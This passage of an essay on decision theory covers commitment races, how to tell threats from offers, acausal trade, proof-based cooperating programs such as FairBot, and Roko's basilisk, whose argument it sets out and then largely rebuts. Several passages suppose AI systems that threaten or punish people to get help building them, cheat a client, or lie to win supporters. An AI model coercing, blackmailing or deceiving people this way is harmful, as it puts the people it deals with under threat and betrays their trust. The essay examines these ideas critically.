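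Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee this problem may commit while they are still too ignorant to do it well. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each does better by committing early. People rarely face a severe form of this problem because they can't easily bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat credible. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, though he wrote in 2020 that he thought the question was among the most important to think about.

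Functional decision theorists might hope to avoid the race to commit first, because an agent that always acts as it would have bound itself to act doesn't have to hurry to bind itself. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, grants that this may protect agents from careless commitments, such as those made without considering a fair deal they would gladly have accepted. But two such agents still have a reason not to let their demands depend on each other's, because an agent that adjusts its demand to the other's gives the other a reason to demand more. They are then playing Chicken, and each must choose without seeing the other's move. Each will stand firm if it thinks the other is likely enough to yield, and they may start with different beliefs about who will yield.

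A gentler policy is to ask for a fair share and refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose two people will share $10 if they can agree on a split and will otherwise get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. If you accept slightly less than five times in six, he gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by being greedy. You still get $4 most of the time, while you would get nothing if you always refused.

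The same idea applies to mechanical blackmail. If the victim refuses one letter in every 1,000, chosen at random, the blackmailer collects an average of $999 per letter and loses an average of $1,000, which is enough to deter him if he cares only about money. If he writes to her by mistake, she loses about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. This policy costs her less than always paying even if he is wrong about people like her almost half the time. Always refusing costs less than always paying only if his error rate is below 0.1%.

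But this works only if he knows her policy, can't foresee which letters she will refuse, and loses a lot when she does. If publishing the secret cost him only $1, she would have to refuse more than 99.9% of his letters to make blackmail unprofitable.

He might also commit to sending the letters regardless. DiGiovanni thinks that people who rely on fair policies assume too readily that the other side will choose its best response to their policy. They don't choose their own policy that way, because they don't want others to exploit them, and the other side may reason similarly. The assumption would be safe if nearly every capable agent reasoned in the same way and had the same idea of fairness. But two agents can share a decision theory and still model a situation differently or notice different evidence.

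DiGiovanni also discusses Yudkowsky's procedure for compromising when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts with the split it considers fair, perhaps 100 each, and then lists other deals it would accept. Each deal is worse for it than the last and slightly worse for the other side, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet at a deal that wastes a little but is better than fighting. Neither side can gain by starting with a greedier demand.

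However, a side that expects its opponent to back down may not want to take part in the procedure. It may fear that the opponent will demand more once the worst kind of conflict is ruled out. The opponent could promise not to, but that promise is hard to verify because it depends on what the opponent would have demanded without the procedure. DiGiovanni still expects clever agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since more of the agents they meet will accept fair demands than unfair ones. He objects only to the idea that their intelligence or decision theory guarantees this.

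Another proposal, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued in April 2025 that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by committing itself before simulating the other side. Within a week, its author announced a potentially fatal flaw and now claimed only that the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

Nobody has yet found a decision theory that both sides can be expected to follow and that determines which one should yield. A theory can imply that you should refuse a threatener who adapts to you and comply with one who doesn't, but following it can't make the threatener adapt.

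### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats also has to allow trade, or you would refuse to pay the baker and go hungry. The baker won't give you bread unless you pay, just as a blackmailer won't keep your secret unless you pay. Both could make you better off without waiting for payment, but they hold back to get your money.

The usual way to distinguish blackmail from trade is to compare the proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. According to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an online essay, a blackmailer leaves you with two options that are both worse for you than the baseline, and he prefers one of them. In a trade, the proposal is better for you than the baseline. Without some baseline, people could claim that not blowing up your car was a gift to you. But by the time you receive a demand, the baseline is no longer available,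 and you can't infer it from the payoffs still open to you. The essay suggests that "blackmail" may simply be our word for cases where we sense that we shouldn't cooperate but can't fully explain why.

Nozick published an influential essay on coercion in 1969. Most philosophical work focused on coercion since then compares the victim's situation with some baseline, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

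For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would be in the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves his customers worse off than usual, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Nozick's test can also mistake a threat for an offer. If a gang has smashed a shopkeeper's windows every month for years and now proposes to skip a month for $500, the test counts this as an offer because it improves on the normal course of events.

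Frankfurt preferred to compare a proposal with how things would go without the other party's contribution. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, calls this the subtraction baseline. On this baseline, the merchant makes an offer, because without him you would have no goods, and the gang makes a threat, because without it the windows would stay whole. But suppose a child is drowning and a bystander says he will pull her out for $1,000. Without him the child would drown, so his proposal also counts as only an offer, though many people would call it blackmail.

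They may be thinking of what the bystander ought to do. On a moral baseline, he should save the child for free, so he is threatening to make things worse than they should be. This fits many of our judgements. For example, we think strangers owe us silence about our secrets but don't owe us bread. But the two sides may disagree about what they owe each other. When firefighters go on strike, they and the city may each accuse the other of holding people's lives to ransom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Alan Wertheimer, a leading defender of moral baselines, thought that several baselines were useful and that the right one depended on what was at issue.

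A moral baseline also gives poor advice about when to refuse. Even if the bystander ought to save the child for free, your refusal won't save her if he is willing to walk away. One reader of the online essay proposed a different baseline: what the other party would do if it didn't think you responded to incentives. In that case a decent person would save the child anyway, so if he asks you for $1,000, he is blackmailing you and you should refuse. Someone who doesn't care about children would let her drown, so his demand is an offer and you should pay.

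This baseline fits the selective predictor well. The predictor would leave you alone if it thought that demands had no effect on you, so its demand is a threat. The baseline also handles a case that troubles some other accounts. Suppose Jones can't bear Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee. The encyclopedia cites Gorr (1986) for an account that admittedly counts this proposal as coercive. On this baseline, Smith makes an offer if he watches for his own pleasure, and a threat if he started watching so that Jones would pay him to stop.

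Some commercial practices also count as threats. Another reader recalled that nineteenth-century railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to persuade people to buy second-class tickets. The companies would have had no reason to make the benches so uncomfortable if they had thought passengers ignored incentives. But a passenger who refused to travel on those terms might miss her train without changing anything. When deciding whether to refuse, she also has to consider whether enough other passengers would do the same to make the company change its benches.

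This baseline faces two more objections. First, it is unclear what it means to imagine you not responding to incentives, because we would have to say what you respond to instead. Second, a threatener could manipulate the baseline by changing himself. If he made himself enjoy hurting people, he would hurt you even if he thought incentives had no effect on you, so his demand for money would become an offer to stop. You could reply that he would never have changed himself if he hadn't expected people like you to pay. But then you would have to look for the baseline before he changed, and he might have changed even earlier in anticipation of that.

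You can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether you would be better off if the other party had expected you to refuse. The baker would have taken his bread elsewhere, leaving you worse off. You would be better off with the selective blackmailer, who would have found another victim. A blanket predictor would have destroyed your savings. It threatens you by almost any baseline, but if its policy doesn't depend on how people respond, you would be better off as someone who pays.

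This test could give the pragmatic functional decision theorist the rule she needed for resisting extortion. She should ignore a correspondence between her reasoning and a predictor's if the predictor would have left her alone had it expected her to do so. But to apply the test, she has to know what the predictor does to people it expects to refuse, and she may have no record of that.

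## How much must you and the being know about each other?

In every case so far, you have known what the predictor responds to, because someone described the boxes to you or a blackmailer told you his price. Without that information, even a perfect predictor may give you no reason to choose one thing over another.

Suppose you are deciding whether to give $1,000 to a museum. Yesterday a being forecast your decision, and depending on its forecast it either destroyed your savings of $1,000,000 or left them alone. You don't know its rule. It may punish people who keep their money, or it may hate museums and punish people who give. If you think the two rules are equally likely, giving and keeping are equally good signs that your savings are safe, so you may as well keep the $1,000.

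You can add this to the earlier condition for complying. Let q be the probability that the being favours people it expects to give, and r the probability that it favours people it expects to keep their money. Giving is better when

(q − r) × (a − b) × S > c.

If you know that the being rewards giving, q is 1 and r is 0, which leaves the original formula. If q and r are equal, the left-hand side is zero, however accurate the being is and however much is at stake.

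The being may also need you to know its rule. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, observe that writers on Newcomb's problem generally treat the predictor's behaviour as fixed. But a being that wants money for the museum, like any threatener who wants to be paid, gains nothing from a rule that nobody knows. If you can't learn the rule or work it out, you will do the same thing whatever it is, and a good predictor can foresee this. The being's response already depends on your choice, but it has a motive to adopt its rule only if your choice also depends on that rule.

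### Trade between strangers who never meet

The online article *acausal trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they can't communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists.

The idea grew out of attempts to justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should expect to reach the same conclusion, which he called "superrationality". In one of his games, 20 players who can't communicate may each ask for a prize of a billion dollars, but a player gets it only if nobody else asks. If they all reason alike and decide to ask, they get nothing. The best rule for everyone to follow is to ask with a probability of 1 in 20. There is then about a 38% chance that exactly one person asks, so each player wins about $19 million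 on average.

Hofstadter's players are all in the same position and know the rules, so each can predict the others from her own reasoning. Acausal traders may have quite different goals and ways of thinking. Each has to work out that a suitable partner might exist, what it would want, and whether it would do its part.

The article's example has one agent that mainly needs time and another that mainly needs space. Suppose each has an even chance of being somewhere rich in time or somewhere rich in space. In the right surroundings, an agent can produce 10 units of what it wants. In the wrong ones, it can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other agent. If both always work for themselves, each averages 5.5 units. If both work for the other whenever they are in the wrong surroundings, each averages 10.

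An agent that works for a partner gives up half a unit on average and hopes to receive 5 units. It should take part only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the partner exists and will reciprocate. The partner has to be at least as confident about the agent. A commenter on the online post *some doubts about non superintelligent ais* pointed out that you have to find the other agent and "it has to find you", which works like a quadratic penalty. If each independently has a one in 100 chance of identifying the other, both succeed one time in 10,000. You may already have done your half by thinking of the partner, but it may not have thought of you.

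As in Newcomb's problem, a good enough predictor would foresee a plan to back out at the last moment. But according to *acausal trade*, the trade requires both agents to be skilled. If one agent is foolish enough to defect and the other is clever enough to foresee it, neither cooperates. The weaker agent must also have something that the stronger one thinks is worth the trouble of trading for.

### I model you modelling me

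In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models you, but you don't have to model its reasoning, because you know its rule. If neither side has announced a rule, each side has to know what the other predicts about it before it can predict what the other will do.

*acausal normalcy*, an online essay by Andrew Critch, describes the usual science-fiction version, in which humanity simulates an alien civilisation that might be simulating humanity. The simulated aliens then simulate humanity, that simulated humanity simulates the aliens, and so on. In principle, the two civilisations could agree that we make something they find beautiful and they look after some animals for our sake. But if each simulation has to wait for the result of the one inside it, none of them ever finishes.

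The chain can end if each side has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. Suppose you and I each cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other and copy what the simulation does. The chain then stops after 20 levels on average. The last simulation cooperates, the one above it copies that, and so on up to the two of us. But we also cooperate 5% of the time with someone who always defects. Kovařík and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Oesterheld for the general approach of programs simulating each other.

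Critch thinks simulation is an inefficient way to reach agreement in any case. Each side could instead write out an argument about the other. An argument can refer to another argument, or even to itself, without repeating it in full. Computer scientists and logicians have shown how this can work when the two sides are programs.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

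One successful program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described programs like this in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz returned to the idea in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If you submit anything else against a CliqueBot, it defects, and you get at most 1. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs like this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

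CliqueBot only compares its own source code with the other program's, so it doesn't have to predict anything. But this makes its cooperation fragile. If you add a comment to one copy, or translate it into another programming language, the two versions defect against each other even though they would otherwise behave identically. You could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to trust, but you would have to decide in advance which ones deserved it.

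Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. This system can also express facts about programs, because code can be written as numbers. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

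When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. This is surprising because each program's search seems to depend on the result of the other's, so you might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) says that he has asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and that all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave a bad argument for the right one.

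### The proof that two FairBots cooperate

The proof uses Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb showed that if Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself. Surprisingly, this means that a sound system like Peano arithmetic can't prove that sentence for any false P, because it would then prove P too and wouldn't be sound.

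Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev first worked out, goes like this:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it will cooperate and B will be true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
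3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of each part.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional statement, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Both FairBots find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 5 is the main step, and the idea behind Löb's theorem shows how the regress ends. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof and so prove that L is provable. From this and L, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate. By step 4, they then cooperate.

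So if L is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is what L means, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate. The proof is finite, and neither program has to run the other.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", two of these programs defect against each other, so they do worse than two FairBots even though they look more trusting.

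FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues improve on FairBot with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

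Barasz and colleagues give their main proofs for idealised programs that can search through proofs of any length. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. His FairBot checks only proofs shorter than k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects, but two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Two different programs will also cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code, and both limits are high enough.

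Critch thinks this is a challenge to causal decision theory. He imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms, which print their moves at the same time. A program can't take advantage of a FairBot by printing "defect", even though neither printout affects the other, because a FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too. A causal decision theorist can reply, much as she does about the hitchhiker, that she has an ordinary causal reason to submit a FairBot, because the other program will read its code.

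*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the FairBot result a proof of concept, because programs can be fully transparent to each other in a way that people can't. The programs also start with a shared description of the game, which specifies the two possible moves and which one counts as cooperating. Two strangers who have never communicated would also have to work that out.

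### Paying to simulate the other side

Kovařík and colleagues study a less demanding case, in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some of its payoff to do so. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then makes the best reply. The other player doesn't know whether it has been simulated.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers to manage it with an AI system. If Bobble is honest, the money earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble cheats, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice should refuse if she thinks Bobble is more than 20% likely to cheat. Bobble would make more by cheating if she trusted it with the money, so she refuses, and neither gains anything.

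Bobble then shares part of the system's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the system will do. She could check every time, but if Bobble were certain to be honest, she would be wasting $7,000. If she never checked, Bobble would cheat. The two can settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither can gain by changing only their own:

- Alice checks five times in six, and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.
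- Bobble's system cheats 7% of the time.

If Alice trusts Bobble without checking, she makes 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average. If she checks, she avoids the theft but pays the programmer, and makes 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, also $16,250. Bobble makes $25,000 by being honest. By cheating, it makes $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average. Both are much better off than before. But they can still end up where they started, because if Alice expects Bobble to cheat almost every time, she won't pay to check.

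Alice would check just as often if checking became cheaper. At $1,000 she would still check five times in six, because that rate makes honesty and cheating equally good for Bobble. But Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. If checking cost more than $20,000, she would never check.

Knowledge on one side isn't enough here either. Suppose Alice got hold of the code but Bobble had no idea that she could check. Bobble would have no new reason to be honest. Alice would see that it was going to cheat and refuse as before, which would protect her savings but leave her without a partner.

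Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players whenever the only problem is that the simulator can't trust the other player, as long as simulating takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can help one player and harm the other, or harm both.

| Game | What cheap simulation does |
|---|---|
| Each player picks a number, and the simulator wins if they match | Helps only the simulator, who can always match |
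| The simulated player can gain by being seen to commit itself first | Can help the simulated player and hurt the simulator |
| The players run a business, and the simulated player protects her share with a password | Harms both: the simulator would steal the money, so the other player never joins |

In one example of the second kind, the simulated player chooses left or right and the simulator chooses up or down. If the simulator can't see her choice, left is better for her whichever he chooses. He then does best by choosing down, which gives him 2 and her 1. If he can see her choice, she can choose right, and his best reply is up, which gives him 1 and her 2. He therefore does better if she knows he can't see her choice. Similarly, an agent in a commitment race may do better by not learning what the other side has done.

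These results assume that the simulator always makes the best reply to what he sees, so they don't cover a predictor that carries out a blanket threat even when doing so only hurts it. The simulation must also be perfect, and the simulated player must not be able to tell it from reality. In practice, Bobble might give Alice fake code, or change the code after she has read it.

### What a crude model can support

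If you are trying to work out the policy of a being far more capable than you, you are much worse off than Alice. You have no code to inspect and perhaps no record of how the being has treated anyone. You can only guess at what it wants and what it would think worth rewarding.

You can measure how well people's choices track the being's policy the same way you measure how well its forecasts track their choices. Suppose that 31 people in 100 would comply if the being rewarded compliance and 30 would if it didn't, because their guesses about its policy are only slightly better than chance. The being would have to reward 31 people to gain one extra act, so the policy is worthwhile only if that act benefits it more than giving 31 rewards burdens it. A threat would be even less efficient, since the being would have to punish the 69 people who didn't comply to influence one. If it understands people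 well, it also knows how poor their guesses are.

A common reply is that a rough forecast may be enough. Soares and Fallenstein think that problems like Newcomb's can also arise with imperfect predictors. They say it seems wise to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same move as you 90% of the time. With the payoffs used for FairBot, you can then expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the two moves match more than 75% of the time.

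This reply is good when the being's model of you is crude and you know its rule, because a larger stake can make up for a smaller a − b. It is weaker when your model of the being is crude, because q − r can be negative as well as small. Suppose the stake is a million times the cost of complying and a − b is 0.5. You should comply if q exceeds r by more than two in a million. But if r is greater than q, complying makes the bad outcome more likely, and you still bear the cost. With a stake this large, even a slight difference you believe exists between q and r can decide whether you comply, and you may be wrong about which is greater.

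For the reply to work, you need some reason to think that the being would reward this act rather than punish it. A possible reward isn't enough, because the being might also punish the act. The being must also have modelled you, or at least people who decide as you do. And it must either follow its rule however people respond or have reason to expect that people like you will work the rule out.

A very capable being could make this last part easier. If it can foresee what people with crude models will guess, it can adopt the policy they are most likely to think of. You would then only have to find the most obvious policy, as two people separated in a city might both go to the main station. But this works only if one policy is obvious to people like you and also suits the being. If the being's goals are very different from yours, there may be no such policy.

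Critch suggests in *acausal normalcy* that we should think more about what many different civilisations would approve of, and less about bargains with one particular partner, who might treat us badly. He thinks respect for boundaries is a likely candidate, for example getting someone's consent before you enter their home, or another civilisation's consent before you visit its planet. You don't need a detailed model of any one being to guess that many beings would want this. Critch offers respect for boundaries as a starting point and doesn't argue for it at length. One reader worried that a being that knew nobody could match its power would probably have no interest in cooperating, however well weaker beings had guessed what it wanted.

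## Does the argument reach a being that does not yet exist?

Roko's basilisk is the best-known threat from a being that nobody has met. A user called Roko described it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The being is a superintelligent AI that doesn't exist yet and may never.

### Roko's argument

Roko was thinking of a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want after further moral progress. An AI like that could save a great many lives, so it would wish that people had done more to bring it about. Roko suggested that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, but who gave less than all their disposable income to reduce them. Alignment Forum's *Roko’s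 basilisk* preserves this passage. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. One day there will be a superintelligent AI that would have wanted to exist sooner, because of the good it can do.
2. It will be able to model people who lived before it.
3. If its policy is to punish people who foresaw it and didn't help, those people have a reason to help.
4. It will therefore have that policy.
5. You have now foreseen it.
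6. So you should help.

Most retellings end with this advice, but Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, recounts that one commenter thought threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks, rather than more donations, to the institute that hoped to build the AI. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a critical account, he also offered worried donors a cheap way to escape the threat, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum physics, the world constantly branches, so they would win in some branch and keep their side of the bargain.

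You are exposed to the argument only if you know it. Someone who has never thought of the AI will behave the same way whether or not it punishes people, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing her. Roko thought that people who had considered his argument were more likely to be targets, because they had a better chance of working out what the AI would do. Readers named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

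Alignment Forum explains the reasoning with Alice, who lives first, and Bob, a program that someone will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows this in advance because she has read his source code and is certain that he will exist. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, she would see from the code that he wouldn't bother punishing her. But if he follows timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that resembles functional decision theory, he treats his decision and her model of it as linked. It then seems that he can blackmail her before he exists.

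### The post and the ban

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours. Roko had written that the idea gave someone at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind the blog, terrible nightmares, and according to the deletion notice, the post had psychologically harmed some readers. In an angry reply, Yudkowsky told people not to think about superintelligences in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive for blackmail, though he doubted that anyone knew the necessary details. He also banned the topic, a ban that lasted until 2015.

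Most of the LessWrong readers who had commented on the argument rejected it, but many outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's readers believed it. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought Roko's version might be right. He had worried that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. He admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and said as far as he knew the basilisk "does not work". One reader of Bensinger's post thought the 2010 reply showed that Yudkowsky had been scared. He may have been, but his fear isn't evidence that the argument is sound.

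Some people did find the idea distressing. RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community in which 8.8% of 1,606 people said they had felt anxious about the basilisk. Another 11.8% said they had felt anxious but worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not be typical. Roko wrote a few months after the post that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, and he put the chance of the harm he feared at around 1 in 500.

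### What would the AI gain by punishing you?

Newcomb's predictor acts before you choose, but this AI would act afterwards, when it might be able to look up what you did. Your help could then protect you by ordinary cause and effect. So a causal decision theorist who was convinced that the AI would punish her for not helping would have a reason to help. But she would question why the AI would carry out the punishment.

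Once the AI exists, it is in the same position as the gang on Saturday. You have already helped or not, and torturing you would use up resources without making the AI exist any sooner. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's argument. The AI also has no reputation to protect, because it never made the threat and you worked it out yourself.

An AI can't commit itself before it exists, so Roko's word "precommitted" doesn't remove the obstacle. A causal AI might rewrite its decision rule on its first day, but only to influence those who model it after that, and you made your guess about it long before. Its builders could program it to punish people, but then they would be making an ordinary threat, and you would have to ask what they had to gain.

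An AI that follows functional decision theory is harder to dismiss, because it would consider how its policy affects people who model it accurately. Yudkowsky admitted that theories like his own, which allow cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, also cast doubt on this first objection to the basilisk. But he thought the AI could still save resources by letting you believe it will punish you and then not doing it. It has a reason to punish you only if you would have foreseen that it was bluffing.

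A benevolent AI would also count the victims' suffering against the policy. In the earlier example, the threat would persuade one extra person in 100 to comply and oblige the being to punish 69 others. According to RationalWiki, the argument assumes 150,000 deaths for every day without the AI. If the AI considered torturing one person as bad as 1,000 deaths, punishing 69 people would be as bad as an 11-hour delay, so the policy would be worthwhile only if the one extra helper brought the AI forward by more than that. A very effective helper might do so, but most donors wouldn't. Yudkowsky thought the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping was about zero, and said that if he had expected a particular design to do so, he would have built a different AI.

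If the AI arrives after your death, it can punish only a simulation of you. That gives you a selfish reason to help only if you might be the simulation, or if you care what happens to it. The AI would also have to reconstruct you from surviving records, and a poor reconstruction might be a different person.

### Does anyone know enough to be blackmailed?

Nobody can read the AI's code the way Alice reads Bob's, because it hasn't been written yet. Suppose you fear the AI because you read about Roko's post. You would have read the same words and felt the same fear even if the AI was never going to punish anyone, so the AI can spare you without losing any of your help.

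A defender of the argument could reply that you have followed the reasoning behind the threat, not just read about it, and that the AI will follow the same reasoning, so perhaps you are like two calculators working on the same sum. But each calculator can finish the sum, while you can't work out whether punishment is the AI's best policy. That depends on its goals, the resources punishment would use and how many people would give in, and you know very little about any of these. Further reasoning may also lead you both to conclude that people should refuse to give in to such threats, which would make the threats pointless.

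Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He thought two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might manage to trust each other in a prisoner's dilemma, but he asked why anyone would make the same effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threat.

### Refusing the threat

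Under the third premise, the AI punishes people because the threat makes them help. This makes it a selective threatener, so if it predicts people accurately, it will leave refusers alone. It also never has to punish people who give in, so it would punish almost nobody. It would endanger refusers only if it made a blanket threat, and Roko's argument gives no reason to expect one, because the argument relies on the threat being useful.

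In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky recommended accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. Even if you have been inclined to give in, you can still adopt this policy, because the AI hasn't responded to you yet. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally worked out what an equilibrium without blackmail would be. Nobody has shown that timeless decision theory or its relatives would give in to blackmail either, and if one of these theories did, its defenders would count that as a reason to revise it.

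Unlike Newcomb's players, the potential victims can also prevent the threatener from existing. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* points out that the basilisk can't exist unless people cooperate to create it. However, a few builders might be enough. If the AI would reward those who built it and torture those who had thought of it but hadn't helped, each person might help for fear that others would. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody built it.

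### A small chance of a vast harm

Someone may accept all these objections and still worry, because none of them shows that the basilisk is impossible. In the original discussion, one commenter thought the probability of Roko's AI was below one in a billion. Roko answered that with 10<sup>50</sup> lives at stake, the potential gain could outweigh odds that small.

The earlier condition for complying needs one more factor here: p, the probability that there will be an AI that punishes people for not helping. If this were the only AI to consider, you should help when

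p × (a − b) × S > c.

All the doubts so far reduce p or a − b. RationalWiki lists about ten things that must be true for the threat to work, and they are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Nine independent conditions with even odds would all hold one time in 512, which is close to Roko's own estimate. Most of the conditions look much less likely than even odds. But a large enough S can make up for any p above zero, unless a − b is zero.

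The formula leaves out AIs that would punish you for helping. Using the same letters with a prime for those AIs, the condition becomes

p × (a − b) × S − p′ × (a′ − b′) × S′ > c.

Suppose that either kind of AI would harm you a trillion times as much as helping would, and that a − b and a′ − b′ are both 0.5. If the chance of an AI that punishes people for not helping is one in a billion, the first term is 500 times the harm from helping. Whether you should help then depends on how likely the rival AI is.

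| Chance of an AI that punishes helping | First term | Second term | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500c | 0 | 499c |
| 0.9 in a billion | 500c | 450c | 49c |
| 1 in a billion | 500c | 500c | −c |
| 1.1 in a billion | 500c | 550c | −51c |

Changing your estimate of the rival by two in ten billion turns a strong reason to help into a strong reason not to. Nobody can estimate the goals of future AIs that precisely. Making the harm larger increases both terms, so you remain just as unsure which is greater.

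### Which rival is more likely?

It is easy to think of rivals to the basilisk. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer blames humanity for its tortured existence and takes revenge on the last survivors, so its builders could expect no gratitude. An AI that hated blackmail might punish people who gave in to blackmailers, to make blackmail less worthwhile. RationalWiki adds that the basilisk couldn't rule out being in a simulation itself, where a more powerful AI was testing whether it would torture people.

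AIs that want to exist sooner might also make conflicting demands, since a person who gives all their money to one has none left for the others. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined them bidding for supporters. The basilisk offers only to spare people who devote everything they have to it. A second AI adds a reward, a third offers the same terms for one cent, and a fourth drops the threat of punishment. The commenter thought people would support the most generous bidder. Another reader replied that the best liar might win, because an AI could promise anything and break its promises later.

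A defender has one fairly good reason to think the basilisk likelier than a rival that punishes its own builders. An AI that wants to exist has a motive to encourage people to help build it, and threatening its builders would discourage them. But this motive matters only if people's choices track the AI's policy, which is the point in doubt. The reason also doesn't apply to other rivals, such as an AI that punishes people for helping someone else's AI or for giving in to blackmail.

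Philosophers call this the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as a believer, because you would give up something finite for a possible infinite reward. Sci Phi Journal's *Roko's Wager* (2022) notes that this fails if you don't know whether to believe in the Christian God, Zeus or some other being that might punish the wrong choice. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* calls the objection extremely effective, but acknowledges that Pascal has able contemporary defenders. Roko reportedly agreed in 2020 that his own argument has the same flaw. In religious studies, Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) examines such thought experiments as "implicit religion".

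*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* tries to narrow the field of gods by arguing that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion when they face the wager. A Jewish Pascal, a Christian Pascal and a Muslim Pascal could then each consider only their own. Even if this is right, it does little to help a defender of the basilisk. A religious person may have a tradition, a community and what she takes to be evidence, whereas the only reason to single out the basilisk is that someone wrote a famous post about it. And if different people may each consider only one being, they will reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

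### Pascal's mugging

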